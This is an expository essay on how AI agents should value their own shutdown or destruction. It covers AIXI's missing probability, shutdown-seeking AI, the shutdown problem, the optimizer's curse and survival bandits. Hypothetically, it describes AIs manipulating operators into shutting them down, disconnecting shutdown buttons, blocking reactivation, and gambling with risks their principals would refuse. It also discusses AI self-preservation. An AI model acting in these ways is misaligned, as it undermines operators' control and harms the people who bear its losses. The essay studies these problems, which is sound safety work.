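A program might also stop printing because the hypothesis makes no further predictions, even though the world continues. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that this interpretation of the missing probability, called the semimeasure loss, is as natural as interpreting it as death. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match the agent's actual chance of dying.

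On Wyeth and Hutter's reading, the agent has a family of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the ways the history could continue. To evaluate a policy, they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to one. The result is the policy's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the family, which amounts to assigning all the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

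If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, just as death does. They differ when the lowest reward is something else. For the robot whose designer lowered its reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the worst continuation now gives a reward of −1 at every step, so the robot compares −0.4 with −1 and stays in service. The reversal in Theorem 8 disappears because the value of the missing part shifts with the other rewards.

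Interpreting the gap as ignorance can also make an agent bolder. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before.

| Treatment of the missing half | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
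|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

The worst-case rule favours action 2 because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1, the lowest in this environment. If the missing half is death, an agent that always takes action 2 will get an average reward of 2/3 whatever it believes, so an agent that treats the missing half as ignorance picks the worse policy.

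Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale instead. Rescaling ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting. If those hypotheses indicated that the agent would die, rescaling discards that information, which is why action 2 looks best in the last row.

Under suitable conditions, the worst-case rule also allows a computation to approximate a policy's value from below, which the death reading does not guarantee once rewards can be negative. This mathematical advantage makes the theory easier to work with, but it is not evidence about whether a processor will survive a surge.

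In one generalized version of AIXI, the designer assigns a utility to every history, including those that stop. For example, a history that ends with a valve open could be worth 1, and one that ends with it jammed could be worth 0. Endings then no longer get a value of zero by accident, but the designer has to decide what each one is worth.

### Agents that model themselves as outside the world

These calculations assume that the agent can represent its own end. AIXI can partly do this, since some of its programs predict that its observations will stop. But because AIXI is a dualist agent, it has no hypothesis in which an event in the world changes how it reasons, and this flaw causes the *Anvil Problem*.

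This matters most for actions that destroy an agent's capabilities. Suppose the surge would disable the robot's arm and scramble its processor's arithmetic, but leave the processor running. An AIXI-like robot could predict the loss of its arm, because that is a fact about the environment, and would count it against the surge. But it would still expect to choose perfectly afterward, so it would give no weight to the damage to its reasoning.

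In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, one speaker proposes leaving these beliefs alone and training the agent with rewards, so that the designer can keep AIXI's method of prediction. The other replies that punishment comes too late once AIXI has smashed itself with an anvil. The dialogue also reports Hutter's suggestion that a person could watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil, which would give AIXI evidence before the damage occurred.

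Such training could keep the agent away from anvils, but it would not correct the underlying belief. According to the dialogue, AIXI could even learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at the cells that store its memories, yet remain confident that damage to its body would never corrupt those memories. The overseer has to anticipate the dangers, since a robot that has learned not to lift anvils may still not recognize that a surge of current could damage it.

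A more direct fix is to let the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, joint AIXI, in their paper on embeddedness. They prove that in a very simple environment, where each action is returned as the next reward, there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its own actions well, so strange actions can distort its beliefs about the environment.

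In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself, so whether it would fail in practice is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one lets joint AIXI learn deterministic environments. But rescaling removes the shortfall in probability that could have represented death.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also starts from agents whose hypotheses cover their own behaviour and the environment together, and it points to another weakness of joint AIXI. When joint AIXI interacts with an environment from its usual class, the resulting history may not fit any of its hypotheses. An agent that gains the ability to represent damage to itself can therefore lose some of the guarantees that made AIXI attractive.

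### Agents that seek variety

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) sets out the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent has no external reward and tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. The measure of variety is entropy, which is highest when many outcomes are equally likely. An agent that chooses evenly among five actions has an action entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61, which falls to zero if only one action is left.

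*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) places such an agent in a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent loses one unit of energy per step and cannot tell whether a source has food until it gets there. At zero energy it can only stay where it is, so it can gain no more entropy, and that state has a value of zero in the model.

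The agent wandered widely when its energy was above about 15 units, half the maximum, and headed for food when it was lower. It received no reward for surviving, but it kept itself alive for the same reason as the agent in Theorem 7, because action entropy is never negative and death was worth zero.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that this result depends on how the model represents death. An agent that dies breaks down physically and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. A pure entropy-seeker with a realistic model should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that such agents survive only because the model separates the agent's actions from the rest of the world in advance.

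The strength of the objection depends on which entropy the agent is rewarded for. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulations reward only the entropy of the agent's own choices, and a dissolved agent makes none. A version that also rewarded varied states of the world would be more vulnerable to the objection, because the agent's remains could take many forms. Even in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version, the designer has to specify what counts as a choice, which is the separation Kiefer has in mind.

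Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents try to reach preferred states and reduce uncertainty. This agent minimises a cost, so the designer has to set a price for dying. They tried three:

| Price of dying | Preference for death that the price implies | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, as acceptable as any other state | Random and self-destructive; being nearly dead ranked above being well fed |
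| 100 | 0.37 | Survived and explored |
| 1,382 | One in a million | Survived far longer but kept to a small part of the grid |

If death carries no penalty, the agent incurs penalties while alive and none afterwards, much like the agent with negative rewards in Theorem 8. Only the highest penalty for death is consistent with the rest of the model, which already gives zero energy a preference of one in a million. The penalty implied by that preference adds up to about 1,382 over an endless future at a discount factor of 0.99. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote nevertheless used a penalty of 100 in their main experiments because it gave the most informative behaviour.

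The value assigned to death mattered for agents that chose actions with some randomness. It made little difference for agents that almost always took the best action, because it changed the value of every action by nearly the same amount. A badly chosen value for death can therefore go unnoticed in one version of an agent but affect the behavior of another.

### Giving an agent the goal of shutting down

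Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an AI once it becomes dangerous. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't rely on a rule that a clever agent may find a way around. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would still be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

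Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea into a proposal to give an AI one final goal, to be shut down, and to put obstacles in its way. The designers would remove the obstacles once the AI had done useful work. If they feared it might learn to hack, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. An AI that learned to break codes would then use that skill to switch itself off.

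They claim three benefits:

- **An easier goal to state.** "Promote human flourishing" is hard to define, whereas a designer could define shutdown as computer use below some threshold and reward the AI in training for reaching it.
- **Less reason to gather power.** An AI with access to its own off-button can press it and be done.
- **A built-in alarm.** A released AI that acquires a dangerous capability shuts down, which removes the threat and alerts its operators.

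Even this goal can go wrong in training. An AI that earns rewards for pressing a button may come to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that building the goal into the reward structure, as Martin and colleagues do with negative rewards, may avoid this problem.

The main objection to making an AI prefer shutdown, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the AI will manipulate people into switching it off. Suppose an AI receives −1 at every step until shutdown, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it is shut down after completing its assigned task in ten steps, its total is about −6.5. If it can frighten its operators into shutting it down after three steps, its total is about −2.7, so it prefers to frighten them.

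Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a slower route to shutdown. If an AI misbehaves, its operators could first leave it too little computing power to manipulate anyone, and switch it off only later. If this delay adds 20 steps, the AI loses 9.1 in total by frightening people, and doing its task becomes the better choice. They add that a shutdown goal lets designers fail safely. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, its operators can switch it off and adjust the next version.

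This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures but weaker for an AI that can do serious harm in the three steps before anyone responds, since shutting it down later doesn't undo the harm. A slow shutdown also works only if the operators can impose it on an AI that is already misbehaving. As a fallback, Goldstein and Robinson propose using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then deploying AIs with other goals. They acknowledge that the deployed AIs would lack the built-in alarm.

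Another difficulty is what the AI counts as its own end. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI that regards all its copies, or all similar systems, as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they had all stopped. An AI that seeks only a temporary shutdown might set up defences first, so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. Goldstein and Robinson expect less of this from an AI that seeks permanent shutdown, but such an AI might first try to prevent anyone from switching it back on.

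The AI might also build helpers that do not share its goal. Goldstein and Robinson answer that it would face the same problem as human designers, and so would probably make its helpers seek shutdown too. This comparison is incomplete because human designers have to live with what their systems do later, while this AI cares about its helpers only until it is switched off.

Soares and colleagues preferred an agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Their method balances the value of the agent's ordinary goals against the value of shutting down, so that neither outcome is better for the agent. This balance must be exact. The robot that earns 0.6 per step, for example, still prefers to continue if its designer lowers every reward by 0.59, but prefers to end if the designer lowers them by 0.61.

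Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to control whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to be exactly balanced between seeking and avoiding shutdown than to train it to seek shutdown. The latter only requires that the agent prefer shutdown by some margin.

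## Judging a self-destructive action when the agent's model may be wrong

An agent can use the break-even formula to work out the lowest probability of an offer being genuine at which it should accept. It still has to estimate the actual probability, using sensors that sometimes misread and a model of the world that may be wrong.

### False signals

Suppose that one offer in 1,000 is genuine, and that the maintenance robot's detector is right 99 per cent of the time, for genuine and false offers alike. If the detector signals "genuine", the probability that the offer is genuine is about 9 per cent, not 99 per cent. Out of 100,000 offers, 100 are genuine and 99,900 are false. The detector signals "genuine" for 99 of the genuine offers and 999 of the false ones, so only 99 of these 1,098 signals are correct.

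With a 0.09 probability that the offer is genuine, the robot should decline even if a genuine offer is worth 200. Accepting would break even at a probability of 0.30, assuming as before that declining is worth 60 and a false offer is worth nothing. The probability that an offer is genuine depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all offers that are genuine. If the base rate were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the same signal would imply a probability of 0.50. An agent that has rarely or never met such an offer may have to guess the base rate.

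More evidence can make up for a low base rate. If a second detector with independent errors also signals "genuine", the probability that the offer is genuine rises from 0.09 to 0.91. A third such signal raises it to 0.999. The robot should accept after two signals if a genuine offer is worth 100, but wait for the third if it is worth 65, because the break-even probability is then 0.92. Reading the same detector three times can't replace independent detectors, because a stuck detector gives the same wrong answer every time.

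The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the detector. If someone who knows how it works designs false offers so that half of them pass, an offer that passes has only a 0.2 per cent probability of being genuine.

### Errors in the argument itself

Suppose that the robot has collected enough evidence to calculate a probability of 0.99. The calculation may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

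P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flawed argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

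The robot's estimate is very high instead of very low, and Ord and colleagues note that doubt then works in the opposite direction. If the robot trusts its argument with probability 0.9, and puts the chance of a genuine offer at 0.2 if the argument is flawed, the result is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.911

The chance that the offer is false has gone from 1 per cent to nearly 9 per cent. Whether this changes the decision depends on how much a genuine offer is worth:

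| Value of a genuine offer (G) | Break-even probability | Choice at 0.99 | Choice at 0.911 | Trust in the argument needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | Accept | Accept | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.60 | Accept | Accept | 0.51 |
| 80 | 0.75 | Accept | Accept | 0.70 |
| 65 | 0.92 | Accept | Decline | 0.92 |
| 61 | 0.98 | Accept | Decline | 0.99 |

Doubt about the argument therefore matters most for an agent that is already doing well and stands to gain little.

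Modest doubts about each part of an argument are enough to lower trust in it to 0.9. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to be good enough for the purpose. For the robot, these might be the physics of electric motors, its description of this motor, and its arithmetic. If their probabilities of being good enough are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.96, the product is about 0.90.

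The error rates that Ord and colleagues collected also suggest that 0.9 is not an especially pessimistic figure. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 per cent of statistical results. A search routine in a widely used Java library had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. These are human errors, and an artificial agent may make fewer slips in arithmetic, but that does not help if its description of the world leaves something out.

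One objection is that the doubt never ends, since any argument that an argument is sound could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument reduces it. If the robot has two independent arguments, each with a 0.1 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01. If one sound argument is enough to justify the 0.99, the combined estimate is about 0.98, and the robot can accept at G = 65. Independent arguments are hard to find, however, because two calculations by the same robot rely on the same memory and sensors, and both lack any information its designer left out.

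### The optimizer's curse

When an agent compares many plans, the plan that looks best is often the one whose value it has overestimated most. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

Suppose that three plans are all worth 0, and that the agent's estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, so its average disappointment is 0.85. With thirty plans, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on the paper.

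The curse weakens when the plans differ in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, replaced some of the paper's simulation results after a reader noticed an error:

| Gap between one plan's true value and the next | Chance of picking the best plan | Average disappointment, as first published | Corrected figure |
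|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes an estimate over-optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If the agent knows equally little about every plan, the one with the highest estimate is still its best choice. But if it knows some plans much better than others, choosing the highest estimate can lead it to a worse plan. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

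The robot's choice between the wrench and a list of untried, irreversible plans has the same structure. It knows from long experience what the wrench achieves, but its estimates for the other plans are rough. The more of them it considers, the more likely it is that one will mistakenly look better than the wrench. The robot can go back to the wrench after overestimating an ordinary plan, but not after overestimating the surge.

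Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the agent decides what values plans of this sort usually have. It then combines this prior with each estimate, and chooses the plan with the highest result. When both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the calculation is

revised value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

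Suppose that irreversible plans are worth 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the robot's estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 20. Then w = 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. A plan with an estimated value of 90 has a revised value of 45 + 0.2 × (90 − 45) = 54. This is less than the 60 the robot gets by carrying on, so it should decline. If a better study cut the standard deviation of the error to 5, w would be 0.8, the revised value would be 81, and the robot should go ahead.

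The same formula raises an estimate that falls below the prior mean, and an agent with a good prior is right on average, so the correction is not pessimistic. But several commenters on the essay ask where the prior should come from, and this is a serious problem for a self-destructive action. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prior from data at Meta, which runs large numbers of randomised experiments. It also adjusts the correction to each experiment, which makes the correction less sensitive to a wrong prior. The robot has no record of its own past self-destructions, but it could use the records of other robots, if any exist and those robots' situations were similar enough.

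The best correction also depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes estimating the value of the chosen option from minimising regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. An owner drawing up a budget needs an accurate value for the chosen plan, while the robot mainly needs to know whether the plan is better than the wrench.

### Four decision rules compared

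An agent might trust its probabilities so little that it would rather not use them. Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* treats maximin and minimax regret as rules for decisions under ignorance, separately from decisions under risk. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best the agent could have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. An agent that caps its chance of ruin still uses probabilities, because it maximises expected utility among only those actions whose chance of irrecoverable loss is below a fixed limit.

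In the simpleton gambit, an agent that follows maximin always declines, because the worst outcome is 0 if it accepts and 60 if it declines. An agent that follows minimax regret compares how far each choice could fall short of the alternative. Accepting a false offer falls short by 60, and declining a genuine offer worth G falls short by G − 60, so the agent should accept when G is above 120.

| Rule | G = 65 | G = 100 | G = 200 |
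|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Accept if p > 0.92 | Accept if p > 0.60 | Accept if p > 0.30 |
| Maximin | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Minimax regret | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| Expected utility, with at most a 5% chance of a false offer | Accept if p ≥ 0.95 | Accept if p ≥ 0.95 | Accept if p ≥ 0.95 |

Neither of the two rules that ignore probability handles the gambit well. Under maximin the agent declines a near-certain offer of a million, and under minimax regret it accepts an offer of 200 that is almost certainly false. An agent that has just read three detectors knows a good deal about p, even if it can't give an exact value. If it can narrow p to between 0.5 and 0.95, it can calculate expected utility with the worst value in that range. At p = 0.5, accepting is worth 50 for G = 100 and 100 for G = 200, so the agent declines the first offer and accepts the second. Pessimistic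 learning agents apply this idea to a set of models of the world.

The cap is easier to defend, since it leaves the agent free to act on strong evidence. But at G = 200 and p = 0.9, an agent with a 5 per cent cap gives up an expected gain of 120. A cap also needs a definition of ruin. In the table, ruin means accepting a false offer. If it instead means losing the ability to act, then accepting any offer is certain ruin, and the agent should refuse however good the evidence is. That may be the right definition for a designer who never wants an agent to disable itself, but it rules out every offer in advance instead of weighing the risk.

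### Small risks taken many times

An agent can keep the risk of each action below a cap and still face a high total risk of destruction. If it takes an action 100 times, with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each time, its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent over 100 actions, the risk of each action must be no more than about one in 2,000.

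*The Precautionary Principle* (Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues, 2014) defines a ruin problem as one with a non-zero probability of irrecoverable losses. NECSI, a complex-systems research institute, summarizes the same work in *precautionary principle* and concludes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for such problems, because small risks that look reasonable add up to make irreversible harm certain.

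Expected utility can handle much of this accumulation if the agent counts everything it would lose. Suppose that a safe method gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky method gives 1.1 but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent after each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe method is worth 10 and the risky one 10.09, so the agent takes the risk. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 100 and about 55. The agent then refuses the risk because it would lose more if destroyed, and it needs no special rule against ruin. The calculation goes wrong when the agent compares only the rewards for a single step.

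The figure of 0.37 also assumes that each use carries an independent 1 per cent risk. The 1 per cent could instead reflect model uncertainty. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that a procedure is always safe, and otherwise the procedure is always fatal, then surviving it once proves that it is safe, so the chance of surviving 100 uses is 0.99. Most real risks lie between these cases. An agent that has survived many uses has some evidence that the risk is low, but it may also have been lucky.

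Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to systemic ruin, and recommend standard risk management for localised harm. A burnt-out robot is localised harm to its owner, who can buy another, but it is ruin for the robot if the robot's utility depends on its own future work. Their argument therefore does not by itself show that an owner should want a robot never to destroy itself. It applies more directly to a robot design installed in every pumping station in a country, where one mistaken belief could disable all the robots together.

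### When the threat of termination changes behaviour

Two agents that both aim only to maximise reward can behave quite differently if only one accounts for the possibility of being forced to stop. Researchers study this with survival bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and has to balance trying new options against using the best one found so far. In a survival bandit, the agent also starts with a budget that rises with each gain and falls with each loss, and it must stop permanently when the budget reaches zero.

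*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) shows how much harder this makes learning. In an ordinary bandit, a good agent's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The paper proves that no policy can achieve this in a survival bandit. Even a perfectly informed agent can lose its whole budget through bad luck. Suppose the best option wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1, and the agent starts with a budget of 3. If it always chooses that option, it has a 0.064 probability of losing its first three rounds, and so its whole budget. Over unlimited rounds, its probability of ruin is about 0.30.

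An ordinary bandit agent can spend its early rounds exploring, but those rounds are the most dangerous ones here. Riou and colleagues find that a successful agent has to start with options that already seem good, explore once its budget has grown, and then settle on the best option. They look for policies that cannot be improved in one environment without doing worse in another. Orseau and Ring similarly concluded that no learning agent facing the gambit can be optimal in every environment.

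In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) assume that the agent already knows the probabilities, which separates the effect of possible termination from the difficulty of learning. The agent's budget cannot fall below zero, so it can never lose more than it has left. They call this limited liability. It encourages the agent to gamble, while the prospect of future rewards encourages caution.

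In their example, an AI assistant answers a person who will end the conversation if satisfaction drops to zero. The person's reactions are worth 10 (satisfied), 1 (neutral), −20 (dissatisfied) or −100 (very dissatisfied). Satisfaction now stands at 10 and one answer remains:

| Action | Possible results | True expected reward | Expected reward to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
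| Give a moderate answer | 10 with probability 0.9, −20 with 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 with probability 0.95, −100 with 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

The extreme answer is worse than the moderate one overall. It looks better to the assistant because it is less likely to have a bad result, and the assistant loses the same 10 whichever bad result ends the conversation.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions under which each tendency prevails. An agent whose budget can absorb every possible loss in the remaining rounds takes the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget and many rounds to go, it tends to choose the action most likely to let it survive, because even a slightly better chance of survival protects many future rounds. With a small budget and few rounds left, it tends to gamble, since it has little future to protect.

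A game with two coins shows the switch. The silver coin always pays 1. The gold coin pays 10 or costs 10, with equal probability. An agent starts with a budget of 1 and plays three rounds. If it plays as well as possible after its first choice, it ends with 6.5 on average by taking silver first and about 6.9 by taking gold first. Over ten rounds, taking silver every time gives 11 for certain, while starting with gold gives about 10.

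Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave this game to five language models available in 2025, in a small test that they describe as qualitative. The three models with reasoning abilities chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game when the prompt let them compute for as long as they needed. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. The two models without reasoning abilities chose silver in both games. The test is too small to show how often models behave this way, but it suggests that better planning can make an agent more reckless as well as more careful.

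Limited liability creates a conflict with the principal, who may have to bear the whole loss. When accepting a false offer leads to damage worth −40, the principal's break-even probability for G = 100 is 0.71, but an agent that ignores what happens after its own end accepts above 0.60. At probabilities between 0.60 and 0.71, the agent accepts an offer that its principal would refuse.

A heavier penalty for the bad outcome does not help, because the agent cannot lose more than its remaining budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal can instead add rewards for outcomes that a safer action can produce but the dangerous action cannot. In the example, only asking for more detail produces a neutral reaction, so the principal could raise the reward for that reaction. Giving the agent a longer horizon can also help. But their results assume a single resource and an agent that knows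 all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so the exact point at which a real agent would switch remains uncertain.

### When carrying on may be fatal too

The cautious choice is less clear when the agent may be in danger even if it declines the self-destructive action. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that sensible precaution requires considering every option, including leaving things as they are, and counting missed opportunities as losses. Otherwise, precaution leads to what Munthe calls decisional paralysis, since every option carries some risk.

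Treating ruin as an infinite cost has this problem. If the surge and the wrench both have some chance of destroying the robot, however small, both have an infinite expected cost and the robot cannot rank them. A finite cost avoids the problem. Suppose that an agent which declines the gambit has a probability q of being destroyed before it earns anything, and that this danger does not affect what it gets by accepting. Declining is then worth 60 × (1 − q):

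| Chance that carrying on is fatal (q) | Value of declining | Break-even probability, G = 65 | Break-even probability, G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the last row, a single positive signal leaves 9 per cent, which is enough for the agent to accept an offer of 100.

The rules that ignore probability give different results as soon as q is above zero, even if q is one in a billion. Maximin no longer favours either choice, because the worst outcome of declining is now also 0. Minimax regret now favours accepting at G = 65, where it previously favoured declining. If the offer is genuine and carrying on is fatal, an agent that declines gets 65 less than it would have by accepting, which is more than the 60 it would lose by accepting a false offer.

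Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, shows that an agent which maximises expected discounted reward can be cautious or reckless near a catastrophe, depending on whether its situation is improving. The agent has a position on a line, measured as its distance from a catastrophe it cannot recover from. At each step, it chooses between a safe move and a gamble:

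| Situation | Safe move | Gamble | Best policy near the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | +1 | +24 with probability 0.65, otherwise −30 (average +5.1) | Take the safe move within 30 steps of the catastrophe |
| Declining | −16 | +30 with probability 0.4, otherwise −50 (average −18) | Gamble within 16 steps of the catastrophe |

When things are improving, the agent passes up the option with the better average outcome until it can survive a loss. When things are getting worse, the supposedly safe move would be fatal within 16 steps, and only a lucky gamble can keep the agent alive longer. Chen found this gambling close to the catastrophe in all 69 declining environments tested. A simple learning agent that did not know the rules in advance also learned both behaviors.

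If floodwater will destroy the maintenance robot tonight whatever the robot does, and nobody else needs its processor or could rescue it, keeping the processor intact has no value, so the surge is the better choice if it has any chance of working. Munthe proposes that precaution should weigh more heavily when the agent has a "good enough" option, one that avoids the most drastic risks with tolerable downsides. The wrench is such an option on an ordinary day but not during the flood.

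An agent should scrutinize its belief that it is doomed as carefully as its belief that an offer is genuine. Suppose the robot calculates a 0.95 chance that the flood will reach it, trusts the calculation with probability 0.9, and puts the chance at 0.1 if the calculation is flawed. The corrected chance is 0.865. This raises the value of carrying on from 3 to 8.1, and the break-even probability for G = 65 from 0.05 to 0.12. An agent that overestimates its danger will give up its future too readily, and anyone who wants it to destroy itself has a reason to exaggerate that danger.

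*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) models an agent that learns in unfamiliar situations, where it either commits to an action or abstains. Losses can grow without limit as situations become less familiar, and one theorem shows that committing carelessly once can produce an infinite expected loss. If every situation is highly unfamiliar, the agent cannot explore safely, and its best policy is to abstain forever. That advice depends on abstaining being safe, as it is in the model, so it may not apply to the robot in the flood, for which waiting is also risky.

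### Promises too large to ignore

When utility has no limit, a large enough promise can outweigh any doubt, as in the gambit. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite reward justifies religious practice. The corrections for false signals and flawed arguments do not solve the problem, because they lower the probability that the promise is true, but not to zero.

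The same reasoning can also make an agent too cautious. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need to take it seriously. Critics could object that a large enough claimed disaster would then rule out almost any action. An agent that assigns an enormous loss to its own destruction has this problem, because someone could stop it from ever turning a wrench by claiming that the wrench might set off a bomb.

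One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Munthe objects that any threshold looks arbitrary, and that ignoring grave dangers merely because they are uncertain goes against the reason for worrying about them. A threshold applied to single actions also fails when risks accumulate. An agent that ignores every risk of up to one in 1,000 could take 1,000 risks of that size, which together give it a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed.

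Another reply is that someone could also promise a vast reward for refusing. Munthe discusses the similar objection to Pascal's wager that religions make incompatible demands. The promises cancel out only if the agent has no reason to think either more probable, and even a slight difference matters when the rewards are enormous. A stronger version of the reply is that carrying on could also lead to an enormous reward. Suppose an offer of a million has a one-in-1,000 chance of being genuine, so accepting is worth 1,000. If an agent that declines has a one-in-500 chance of later finding an offer of the same size that it can verify, the value of declining rises from 60 to 2,060. An agent that takes enormous rewards seriously should therefore place a high value on its own future.

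The most promising reply is that the agent should find larger offers less believable. If the probability halves every time the promised reward doubles, the expected value stays the same, and the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse can produce this effect, but only under the right assumptions about the error. With a fixed error of 20, the revised value in the earlier example exceeds 60 for any estimate above 120. If the standard deviation of the error is instead half the estimate, the revised value is about 47 for an estimate of 90 and about 45.4 for an estimate of 1,000. The agent falls back on its prior in the second case because the huge estimate carries almost no information.

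Under a prior that favours short programs, a reward's probability can fall far more slowly than its size grows, because a program needs only a few more symbols to write 10¹⁰⁰ than to write 1,000. AIXI avoids this problem when its rewards have an upper limit, as in Orseau and Ring's model. A designer who leaves utility unlimited has to make sure the agent's probabilities shrink fast enough.

None of this gives an agent a reason to dismiss moderate probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers its own objection by pointing out that the mugging argument concerns tiny probabilities and does not apply to risks that people have reason to consider likely. Nor does it apply to a robot that declines a reward of 65 because the offer has a 9 per cent chance of being false, since the robot is choosing a certain 60 over an expected 59.

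## Why an agent cannot learn about fatal actions by trying them

An agent normally learns how dangerous an action is by taking it and observing the result. The maintenance robot can learn this way that its wrench slips, since it can pick the wrench up and try again, but a surge that burns out its processor leaves it unable to learn from the result. Its memory therefore holds only the risks it survived, so it may underestimate how dangerous the world is.

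### What survival does to an agent's beliefs

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability in AIXI's hypotheses as its chance of dying. They prove three theorems about how AIXI's estimate of that chance changes with experience. To do this, they compare each risky world with a safe version in which the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the agent cannot die.

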